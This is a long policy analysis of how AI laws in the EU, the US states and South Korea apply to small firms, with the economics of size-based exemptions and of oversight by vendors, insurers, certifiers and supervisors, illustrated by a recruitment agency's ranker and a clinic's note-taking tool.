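California's rules on automated decisions also start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027, but only those that the state's privacy law covers. Zweifel-Keegan lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- annual revenue of about $28 million
- handling the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year
- earning more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information

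The agency is far below the first two thresholds. The last is less clear, because clients pay the agency and receive applicants' details. But the law does not treat this as a sale when the applicant directs the business to pass the details on, so an agency that asks permission is probably not covered. A large client that is covered may still write some of its duties into the agency's contract.

Even for a covered firm, the rules apply only if the output substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, the firm needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The agency's recruiters might meet these requirements for the 12 applications they read, but not for the other 48. Reading those as well, at three minutes each, would take 720 hours a year, or about 40% of a full-time job.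 The agency could perhaps manage that, but it would lose much of the time the software was meant to save.

A covered firm that doesn't pass must tell applicants how the software works before using it. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The firm doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the software solely to assess whether someone can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

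California's employment discrimination law does cover the agency, since it applies to employment agencies and to employers with five or more staff. Since October 2025, regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council have made clear that the ban on discrimination covers automated hiring tools, and have required firms to keep the related records for four years.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has no size threshold either. An employer or employment agency that relies heavily on a scoring tool must have had it independently audited for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

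### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose laws the administration finds too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money under the order, which criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name.

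An executive order cannot repeal a state law. On 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California rules to start on 1 January, so a small firm would be unwise to wait for federal action. The order may, however, discourage states from passing new rules.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It treats hiring as a possible "high-impact" use, for which businesses must manage risks, be able to explain results and arrange human supervision. These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. A firm that only uses another company's AI product in its own work generally counts as a user and does not have these duties.

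The agency would therefore probably be a user if it bought a ranker and kept the scores to itself. If it sold clients access to the ranking, it would probably become an operator and take on an operator's duties. It could pay at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, in administrative fines, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. Compared with the EU, South Korea puts more of the burden on the vendor and less on the small firm using the product.

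### Laws aimed at developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new such model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed an AI safety law that requires an annual independent audit, according to 葉's report.

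The EU sets a lower threshold, presuming under the AI Act that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers of all general-purpose models must document them. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

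Computing power is only a rough guide to how capable a model is, because better algorithms can achieve more with the same computing. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 by training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes any computing later used to fine-tune the model. But the law requires reports only on models above that threshold, so a very capable model trained with less computing may need none. A model below SB 53's threshold can still be above the EU's.

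A better threshold would hardly help the agency's applicants, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and not a ranker that marks people down for career breaks. The EU's rules are a little more useful because they require model developers to describe their models' abilities and limits to companies that build products on them. The ranker's vendor would therefore learn something it could pass on to the agency.

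### The rules compared

| Law | Who it binds | Threshold | What the 15-person agency must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from 2 December 2027) | Providers and deployers | None for deployers | Appoint a competent overseer, follow instructions, monitor, keep logs, tell applicants, suspend and report |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Developers and deployers | None | Give notice, explain rejections within 30 days, correct data, offer human review, keep records |
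| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | Businesses under the state's privacy law | About $28 million in revenue, 100,000 consumers or households, or half of revenue from personal data | Probably nothing |
| California discrimination rules (since October 2025) | Employers and employment agencies | Five staff for employers | Avoid discrimination, keep records for four years |
| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | None | Have a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, notify candidates |
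| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | Businesses that develop AI or offer services built on it | None for high-impact uses | Probably nothing if it only uses the product |
| EU general-purpose model rules (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Model providers | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Nothing |
| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Model developers | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing |
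| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Model developers | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Nothing |

### Which duties need staff that the agency lacks?

Of the four parts of oversight capacity, authority is the easiest for the agency, because the owner can stop using the ranker the same day, as Article 26 may require. It would be harder if a large client insisted on its own ranking platform, because switching that off could mean losing the client.

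The agency also has people who can judge an application, which is most of what Colorado's human review requires. Article 26 goes further and requires the overseer to be competent to oversee the system. An experienced recruiter may not know that the ranker gives lower scores to people with two-column CVs. The provider's instructions should describe such weaknesses, so the agency's competence will depend heavily on the quality of those instructions.

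Lack of information is a bigger problem. Suppose 4% of applicants have had a long career break, and the ranker halves their chance of reaching the shortlist. A typical vacancy would have two or three such applicants, and most likely none would make the final six even if the ranker were fair. Over a year, there would be 720 such applicants. A fair ranker would shortlist about 72 of them, while this one would shortlist about 36. Counting them would reveal the difference, but Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, which may not mention counting. Colorado's new law requires explanations of individual decisions but no check for patterns across them. Its 2024 law would have required larger deployers to look for discrimination but exempted firms of this size. New York City's audit does involve counting, but only by sex, race and ethnicity.

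The laws' procedural requirements are most clearly written as if every firm had specialist staff. A vendor can automate the notices, and a colleague can handle the reviews. But under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so the agency would have to recognise that its shortlists were unlawfully discriminatory before it could report them. The insurer can ask its legal department, but the agency would have to suspect a problem and then pay a lawyer to assess it.

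The clinic would have fewer duties than the agency, although its mistakes could be more dangerous. Colorado's law covers decisions about access to health care, and a drafted consultation note is not normally one. Note-taking software is probably not high-risk under the AI Act either, unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. Medical law and professional rules still require the clinic's doctors to keep accurate notes, but most of the AI laws described here would not require anyone at the clinic to check for the missing allergies.

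## What happens when rules exempt small firms, or bind them equally?

Exemptions spare small firms costs that can exceed the harm a rule would prevent, but they also exempt some dangerous firms and give others a reason to stay small or pretend to be. Equal duties can fail too, because many small firms ignore them and others turn to the largest suppliers. For AI, it would probably make more sense to base thresholds on what a system does and how many people it affects than on how many people a firm employs.

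### The case for lighter rules

Economists call a rule tiered if its requirements are lighter for small firms than for large ones. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modelled a tax on harmful activity, where collecting the tax costs both the firm and the regulator money. They found that if larger firms have lower compliance costs per unit, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off than uniform rules would, and nobody worse off.

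Bradford, in *Does Size Matter*, gives a simpler version. Suppose that a rule costs every firm a fixed amount F, plus a for each unit of activity, and prevents harm worth b per unit. The rule then costs more than it is worth in any firm whose activity is below

F / (b − a)

Suppose that testing software that ranks job applicants for bias costs $20,000 a year plus $1 per applicant, and prevents $3 of harm per applicant. Testing then prevents more harm than it costs above 10,000 applicants a year. An employer with 2,000 applicants would spend $22,000 to prevent $6,000 of harm, so a regulator should exempt it. A 15-person agency with 18,000 applicants would spend $38,000 to prevent $54,000 of harm.

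Bradford points out that the right measure of size depends on the rule. It may be the number of employees for a minimum wage law and a factory's output for a pollution rule. He finds the case for exemptions less clear once he includes the cost of administering them.

### Why small firms can do more harm for their size

According to Bradford, the law professor Richard Pierce argued in 1998 that small businesses commit a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation aims to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Bradford replies that exempting the very smallest can still be justified. If small employers used ranking software so carelessly that testing it prevented $12 of harm per applicant, testing would break even at about 1,800 applicants instead of 10,000. But an employer with 50 applicants would still spend $20,050 to prevent $600 of harm.

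Small firms are also harder to punish. In *Too Small to Regulate*, Basu and Dixit (2014) argue that limited liability makes it difficult to impose severe enough penalties on them. Suppose a firm's carelessness does $2 million of harm and the regulator catches one offender in ten. The fine would have to be $20 million for the expected penalty to match the harm. The insurer could pay that, but a much smaller fine would bankrupt the agency, and raising the fine past that point would not deter it further. Basu and Dixit add that the managers of a large company in effect do some of the government's monitoring.

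Exemptions can also attract harmful activity. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) cites evidence that American production shifted towards new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to dirtier air. Dry cleaners are a common source of toxic pollutants, and according to Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021), four or five national chains might be better for the environment than tens of thousands of small shops.

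### What thresholds do to firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used the kinds of workers American firms employ to estimate what those firms spend on compliance. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, used the ratings to score each occupation, and applied the scores to the wage bills of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

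The share of wages that firms spend on compliance is highest in firms with about 500 employees, where it is 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The share in the largest firms is about a quarter higher than in the smallest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise partly to exemptions, which firms lose as they grow. Beyond 500 employees, firms save money by giving the work to specialists. The researchers found no evidence that uneven enforcement by regulators played a part.

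These figures don't show that rules are easy on small firms. A firm that ignores a rule spends nothing on it. The main estimate also excludes outside accountants and lawyers. In industry surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm of five probably relies on them much more than the average firm does. And because the method depends on people's occupations, it would miss most of the time an owner spends filling in forms.

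*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) covers French firms from 1995 to 2007. In that period, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council to represent its staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also needed a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other things. Far more firms reported 49 employees on their tax returns than reported 50.

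Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of these duties from the number of firms of each size. This number normally falls smoothly as size increases, so a bulge below 50 workers and a shortage above it suggest how much firms would give up to avoid the duties. They estimated that the cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the economy lost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without taking on the duties. Most of the cost grew with the number of workers, which weakens the usual argument for exempting small firms because that argument depends on fixed costs.

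Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, instead attribute the spike in firms at 49 employees to under-reporting. When they counted each firm's employees from payroll records, which are hard to falsify, the spike disappeared. About half of firms just below the threshold declared fewer workers than they had, and this share jumped to about 70% at 50 employees. The headcount on the tax return did not affect the tax bill, so inspectors had little reason to check it. But it was often the only public figure for a firm's size, and firms seem to have followed it in deciding which duties to obey. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49.

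Garicano and colleagues also tried payroll data. The jump at 50 employees was less clear there, but their estimate of the cost was similar because it comes mainly from the shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold. The estimate may still be wrong, since it depends on firms above 50 obeying the rules, and many seem not to have done so. It is therefore unclear how much growth the threshold prevented. The evidence of misreporting looks stronger, and it means that some workers went without protections the law gave them.

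### When the same duties bind everyone

Uniform rules avoid these distortions but create others. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards found in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* that small American firms seem to cope less well than large ones when the number of federal restrictions on their industry grows.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to firms of every size. As passed in 2016, it excused firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process personal data, but only if the processing was occasional, unlikely to put people at risk and free of sensitive information such as health records. Most employers process staff data every month, so few could use the exemption fully, and a clinic could not use it for patient records.

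Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied what websites did when enforcement began in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and used software to record which vendors the browser contacted.

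A week after enforcement began, the number of links between sites and vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly because Google's and Facebook's shares grew. Concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites themselves chose the bigger vendors. They may have done so because they feared fines and bigger vendors have more lawyers.

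By the end of the year, vendor use and concentration were back at their old levels overall, but in advertising vendor use was still 6% lower than before and concentration 6.3% higher. Vendor use had been growing for a decade, so some of the recovery would probably have happened anyway. Sites also had little reason to fear enforcement. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and in a survey 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money and technology they needed. The study covers popular websites, many of which belong to large firms, so it is only indirect evidence about how small firms behave.

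### Combining size with hazard

American workplace safety law considers both firm size and hazard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets standards for private employers of almost every size, but firms with ten or fewer employees need not keep its routine log of injuries. Congress also uses the agency's budget to bar it from routinely inspecting firms that small in industries with below-average injury rates. Inspectors can therefore make a routine visit to a roofing firm with eight workers, but they need a reason such as a complaint or a death to inspect an accounting firm of the same size.

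Any employer that OSHA covers, however small, must report a work-related death within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. Small firms are therefore not fully exempt from reporting job-related accidents, though ITIF (2012), an American think tank that wants policy to ignore firm size, lists this among the burdens they escape.

Safety inspections seem to prevent injuries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress, with no detectable effect on their survival, sales, jobs or wages. Costs may have fallen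 further than injuries because inspections prevented the serious ones, although a few expensive claims can change the total a lot. An average over 409 workplaces can't show whether inspecting a firm of five would work as well.

Regulators cannot inspect every workplace, so they have to choose which ones to visit. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a federal programme in which OSHA sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. OSHA needs injury records to find these workplaces, and the smallest firms don't have to keep any. The exemption saves their owners some paperwork, but it also means this kind of targeting misses the dangerous firms among them.

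Similarly, if an AI law excused small firms from keeping logs, neither the clinics nor anyone else could tell which small clinics were leaving allergies out of their notes.

### Why headcount is a poor guide to AI risk

Stopping at 49 employees limited how much a French firm could produce, but a firm with AI can keep growing without hiring anyone. The 15-person agency could rank 180,000 applicants a year instead of 18,000, and a rule for firms with 50 or more employees would still not cover it. Such a rule would also give a firm of 49 a reason to expand by buying AI instead of hiring a fiftieth person. Misuse can also take few people, as in Mali, where a single consultant probably built the phone surveillance system.

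Work could also move to exempt firms, as American production moved to small plants. If large employers had to test the software they use to rank job applicants and small recruitment agencies did not, a company with 5,000 staff could avoid the cost by handing its recruitment to a small agency. Lawmakers could keep the company responsible for the result, but then it would have to check the agency's software.

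Exemptions can also become outdated. *Remedying regulatory diseconomies of scale* argues that lawmakers weigh harm against cost at an activity's current scale when they write a rule, and that the rule tends to stay the same as the activity grows. An exemption written when one small firm in 20 used AI would allow about five times as much harm once one in four did, even if no firm had become more careless.

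### What small firms do when they can't afford a duty

A small firm may give up AI rather than comply. Without its ranker, the agency would have to read every application, at an extra cost of about $29,000 a year (720 hours at $40 an hour). If testing costs $38,000, the agency will go back to reading the applications. That may be a good result, since an untested ranker would cause $54,000 of preventable harm while saving $29,000. Kaplow shows more generally that driving firms out of a harmful activity can be one of the benefits of regulation, so high compliance costs do not by themselves justify a larger exemption. But the comparison would change if tired recruiters overlooked as many good applicants as the ranker does.

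The agency might also keep the ranker and ignore the rule. If it had a 1-in-50 chance each year of receiving its maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, about €90,000, the expected cost would be €1,800 a year. The risk of a fine alone would not persuade many owners to spend $38,000 on testing, although some would do it because a client insisted or because they thought it was right. A firm that is breaking a rule is also unlikely to report a fault, because the report would lead to questions about everything else.

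Cautious firms may instead buy from the largest vendor, as websites did in the first weeks of the GDPR. The largest vendor can spread the cost of testing over the most customers, so its product may well be safer. But more firms would then share any fault in its model, and the agency would still have nobody who could tell whether the ranker was treating its applicants fairly.

### What should a threshold count?

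The table applies three possible thresholds to five firms. The first covers firms with 50 or more employees, the second covers uses on an official list of high-risk decisions such as hiring and lending, and the third covers firms whose AI affects at least 5,000 people a year. The clinic's 30,000 notes are assumed to concern 10,000 patients.

| Firm and what it uses AI for | 50 employees | Listed use | 5,000 people affected |
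|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery with 5 staff, writes advertisements | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless readers count |
| Recruitment agency with 15 staff, ranks 18,000 applicants | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Clinic with 20 staff, drafts notes on 10,000 patients | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Manufacturer with 400 staff, ranks 2,000 applicants | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Insurer with 5,000 staff, summarises three million reports | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

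The headcount threshold does not cover the agency or the clinic, which together affect about 28,000 people. The list covers the agency but not the clinic, because a consultation note is not a decision, even though an allergy missing from the note could kill someone. Firms can also dispute whether they belong on a list, for example by describing a ranker as only an aid to recruiters.

A rule based on the number of people affected would cover both the agency and the clinic. It would miss a specialist practice that used AI to set drug doses for 200 patients, where each error could be fatal. Lawmakers would also have to define "affected" so that a bakery would not need a compliance officer just because many people saw its advertisement.

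OSHA's approach suggests a combination in which a firm could be exempt only if its use of AI is low-risk and affects few people, and would lose the exemption as soon as either changes. The manufacturer would then have some duties. It could keep logs and report serious failures, but a yearly test that costs $22,000 and prevents $6,000 of harm isn't worth requiring. Firms of every size could reasonably have to report such failures, as they must report deaths at work.

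A threshold also works better when someone other than the firm has the figures it depends on. French firms could understate their size because nobody compared their tax returns with their payroll records. A software vendor that charges by use already knows how many applicants each customer has ranked, and could warn a customer that is close to the limit. This wouldn't work for a firm that runs an open model on its own computers.

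Adding requirements in small steps would reduce firms' incentive to stay just below a threshold. If testing became compulsory at 10,000 applicants and cost $30,000, an agency with 9,900 would have a strong reason to turn away its next client. Lawmakers could require logs once an agency reaches 1,000 applicants, a yearly count of who gets shortlisted once it reaches 5,000, and full testing only at 10,000. But the requirements add up, and the total would likely be hardest on medium-sized firms that have outgrown the exemptions but can't yet afford specialists.

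## Who can oversee AI on behalf of small adopters?

Small firms can hire or rely on outsiders for much of the oversight they lack. The vendor of an AI product is usually best placed to find its faults, an IT contractor can set it up safely, and insurers and regulators can put pressure on both. But if a clinic uses AI to write patient notes, for example, nobody outside the clinic knows what a patient said, so someone there still has to check the notes for errors. Many of these outsiders also make their money from the products they would oversee.

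### What firms already buy

British firms have paid outsiders to look after their cyber security for years. The table shows how many did so in DSIT's latest survey.

| | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Separate cyber insurance policy | 8% | 15% | 24% | 32% |
| Cyber cover within a wider insurance policy | 37% | 40% | 36% | 22% |

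Medium businesses are the most likely to buy in security. DSIT suggests that large businesses rely more on their own experts, and that micro businesses may be unable to afford specialists. Medium businesses are also the most likely to be insured. Counting both kinds of cover, 61% have some, compared with 45% of micro businesses, 55% of small ones and about 54% of large ones, though the figure for large businesses comes from only 76 interviews.

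Micro businesses are so numerous that, on the rough counts used earlier, they still make up about three quarters of the businesses with an outside security provider. Many of the sellers are small too. *Government publishes external research on the Managed Service Provider market* (2025), from the technology trade body techUK, reports that the UK has 12,867 managed service providers, which look after other firms' IT under continuing contracts. They employ about 344,000 people, or 27 each on average. About 680,000 British businesses have an outside security provider, so if managed service providers did all of this work, each would have about 53 customers on average. That is close to the 50 clinics served by the contractor who would cost each clinic 0.1% of its revenue.

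A firm that pays for security may not be paying for anyone to oversee its AI. The contractor may install updates and keep backups without opening a consultation note. Owners can also be unsure what they have bought. In DSIT's survey, 22% of businesses didn't know whether they had cyber insurance, even though Ipsos asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security.

Many micro businesses have no outside help. About 56% have no security provider, and 55% either have no cyber insurance or don't know of any. If the two were unrelated, 31% would have neither. The true share is probably higher, because a cautious owner is likely to buy both.

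### Model providers

The companies that train AI models set rules for how customers may use them. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and medicine without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review advice that AI gives to consumers in fields such as law and health care, but exempts output that one business supplies to another.

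The clinic would satisfy either rule, because a doctor signs each note. The 15-person recruitment agency might break OpenAI's rule if its ranker ran on an OpenAI model, since nobody reads the 48 lowest-ranked applications for each vacancy. OpenAI would be unlikely to find out, because it would receive applications and return scores but wouldn't know what the recruiters did next.

A model provider often notices misuse first because it can compare many accounts. Accidents are harder for it to detect. If the note-taking vendor sends the whole transcript to the model, the provider briefly holds both the transcript and the note, the two documents needed to find an allergy missing from the note. But it may have promised medical customers not to keep either. It also doesn't know which facts matter to the clinic. A remark about penicillin could refer to an allergy or a past prescription, or it could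 be a joke.

The provider can withdraw a faulty model from every customer at once. It can also set safe defaults. For example, a chatbot could ask users who upload a batch of job applications whether a person will read the ones it ranks lowest. Defaults apply even at firms that would never read a policy. In the OECD's survey of small firms on online platforms, 61% used AI, and about three quarters of those used simple, ready-made tools for isolated tasks.

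But the same default has to serve very different customers. A model that avoided mentioning drug doses would work for the bakery but write useless notes for the clinic. The provider therefore has to let business customers change many settings, and some customers will turn off protections they need.

An AI tool's default settings may be the only outside oversight that some firms get. The ONS found that businesses in manufacturing, retail, hospitality and administrative services most often obtained AI through free software. Firms that use free software have no vendor or contractor to call, and the provider earns nothing from them to fund advice.

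### Software vendors

The note-taking vendor is in a much better position to find the lost allergies, because it can see how doctors edit its drafts. Suppose a thousand clinics use the product and doctors put back half of the allergies it leaves out. Each clinic would make about 30 corrections a year, or one every seven working days, too few for anyone there to notice a problem. The vendor would receive about 150 a day. If it normally received ten, it could spot the problem within a day of the update.

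The vendor could also test each update before releasing it, which would take about 1,000 recordings in which a patient mentions an allergy. The old version might leave one or two of these allergies out of its notes, and the faulty one about 20. Checking the notes at 4.5 minutes each and $120 an hour would cost $9,000, or $9 per clinic. A clinic testing alone would pay the full $9,000 and need four months to collect enough recordings.

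Vendors can see some carelessness at the clinic. If a doctor opens the draft from a ten-minute consultation and signs it three seconds later, the vendor can tell from the software's log that nobody read it. Few vendors would want to report this, since the doctor may be the person who chose the product. They could instead make the software ask the doctor to confirm the patient's allergies separately, which takes a few seconds and doesn't accuse anyone.

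All of this depends on the clinic's cooperation. If the draft gets an allergy wrong, the vendor won't learn of the error when the doctor misses it or corrects it only in the patient's main record. The clinic also has to let the vendor test on some recordings, which patients may not like. And the vendor may be a company of 30 people with two engineers who already work late before every release.

### IT contractors and cyber law

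An IT contractor decides which systems an AI tool can reach, who can log in and which records the firm keeps. In an interview for DSIT's survey, the chief executive of one small business said that its IT provider "has the final say in control". A contractor can block an unapproved chatbot on every computer in the office, or stop an AI agent from sending payments. But it cannot judge a consultation note, and it is usually paid to keep systems running, so it is reluctant to switch one off.

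The same access makes contractors attractive to criminals. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) describes a 2024 breach in which hackers reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll through a managed service provider, putting the personal data of about 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans at risk. A contractor that runs AI tools for 50 clinics would be a similar target.

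Lawmakers have responded by regulating the contractors. The EU's main cyber security law, the NIS2 directive, covers managed service providers, as DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) notes. It generally applies to medium and large ones. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate medium and large providers in much the same way, requiring them to register with the Information Commission, manage risks to the systems they rely on and report significant incidents. A regulator could then deal with one contractor instead of its 53 customers.

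The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on 24 November, and that the Lords will take the bill up again on 7 December. Before the duties start, ministers must then pass further regulations, including one that sets how serious an incident must be to require a report. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed an amendment on 19 October that would help it learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen.

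Most contractors would fall outside the new rules. On techUK's figures, the rules would cover 977 to 1,214 of the 12,867 contractors (8% to 9%) if only UK staff count, and up to 2,381 (19%) if staff abroad count too. The contractors covered are the biggest, so they serve more than their share of customers, but a micro business is probably more likely to hire someone local. The government could still designate a small contractor as a critical supplier.

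The bill also leaves out companies that only sell software or install a system and then leave. If the note-taking vendor sold its product that way, it would not count as a managed service provider, even if it sent occasional updates. An online service might come under separate rules for cloud computing, but those rules exempt small companies, including one with 30 staff.

Even a contractor covered by the bill would probably not have to report the missing allergies. The duties concern the security of systems, and software that works as built but writes incomplete notes hasn't obviously suffered a security incident. The bill's customer notification rule would suit AI accidents very well, however. A provider would have to send the regulator a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours, then work out which customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them.

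Warning customers is hard because a genuine warning can look like a scam. A criminal might also ask the clinic to log in and check its patient records. According to Business Quarter, 46% of 1,000 British adults surveyed for Exclaimer, which sells email software, had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. The contractor and the clinic could agree beforehand on a phone number to call to check that a warning is genuine.

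### Insurance companies and the example of boilers

Steam boilers posed a similar problem in the nineteenth century. They could kill people, thousands of small factories used them, and few owners could tell a sound boiler from a corroded one. In the 1850s factory owners in Manchester formed an association to pay for inspections. In 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut and sold inspections and insurance together. Because the company paid when an insured boiler exploded, it had reason to send competent inspectors and to refuse to insure dangerous boilers.

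Explosions later became much rarer, partly because of inspections, but also because of better steel, better designs and new laws, and because many factories replaced their engines with electric motors. The arrangement still works for very small firms. A British café with five staff must have a competent person examine the boiler in its espresso machine at set intervals. An insurance company often supplies an engineer to do this, so the café doesn't have to hire one.

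An insurance company will pay to inspect a customer's use of AI only if it expects to save more than that in claims. Suppose an inspection costs $800 and halves the risk of a claim. If the bakery has a 1% chance each year of a $50,000 claim, its claims average $500 a year, and an inspection saves $250. If the clinic has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, an inspection saves $5,000. The insurance company could therefore afford to inspect the clinic but would only send the bakery a questionnaire.

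A boiler inspector can also measure the corrosion, but a day's visit to the clinic would probably not reveal the lost allergies. The insurer would learn more from claims, but these take years to arrive, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

Shared software is an even bigger difficulty, because clinics that use the same product can fail together, whereas one exploding boiler doesn't set off the others. If an insurer covered a thousand such clinics for $1 million each, a single fault could cost it $1 billion. Premiums based on a 1% chance of a claim would bring in only about $10 million a year.

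Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, effective from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. Small firms may not notice such clauses. Micro businesses in DSIT's survey mostly had cyber cover as part of a wider policy, where an exclusion is easiest to miss.

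Others have begun to sell AI cover. In 2025 a Canadian company, Armilla, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, much as the boiler company combined inspection with cover. These products suit the note-taking vendor better than the clinic, because the vendor has one system to assess and its premium is large enough to pay for the assessment.

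### Certifiers and the example of electrical goods

Fire insurers had a similar worry about electricity in the 1890s. They sent an engineer, William Merrill, to examine the electrical displays at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, and the following year he set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL tests product samples for dangers such as overheating and lets manufacturers put the UL mark on products that pass. Inspectors then visit the factory to check that the goods still match the samples.

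A safety mark lets the bakery buy a toaster without knowing anything about electricity, because every copy is the same and the toaster will be the same next year. An AI product may change overnight, and it may be safe in one use and dangerous in another. A useful mark would have to name a version and a task, such as drafting English-language notes in general practice. Repeating the $9,000 allergy test for each monthly update would cost $108,000 a year, or only $108 per clinic if a thousand clinics split the bill.

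Current AI certificates mostly cover how an organisation manages AI, rather than how well its products work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes how an organisation should set policies, assess risks and assign responsibilities for AI. A companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the bodies that audit against it. An auditor can confirm that a vendor has a process for testing updates, which is useful, but a certified vendor can still release a product that loses allergy information.

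Small firms are unlikely to get certificates themselves, so it makes more sense to certify the software that a thousand clinics use once than to certify each clinic. The British government backs a cyber security certificate called Cyber Essentials, which requires five sets of basic technical controls. DSIT found that 24% of businesses said they had all five in place, but only 5% held the certificate. Among large businesses, 35% held it, compared with 12% of small ones, though the small firms' share had more than doubled in a year. Only 14% of micro businesses had heard of it.

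### Supervisors of shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, European regulators have designated 19 technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, as critical to the financial sector, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The regulators can demand information from these companies, inspect them and issue recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to suspend their use of a supplier.

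In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and two financial regulators oversee them. The regulators can make rules for these suppliers, gather information and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. Suppliers must manage the risks to their services and keep customers and regulators informed during major incidents. The regulators have also agreed to cooperate with their EU counterparts, since many of the same companies are on the UK and EU lists. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* adds that the regulators will periodically check whether each supplier still belongs on the UK list.

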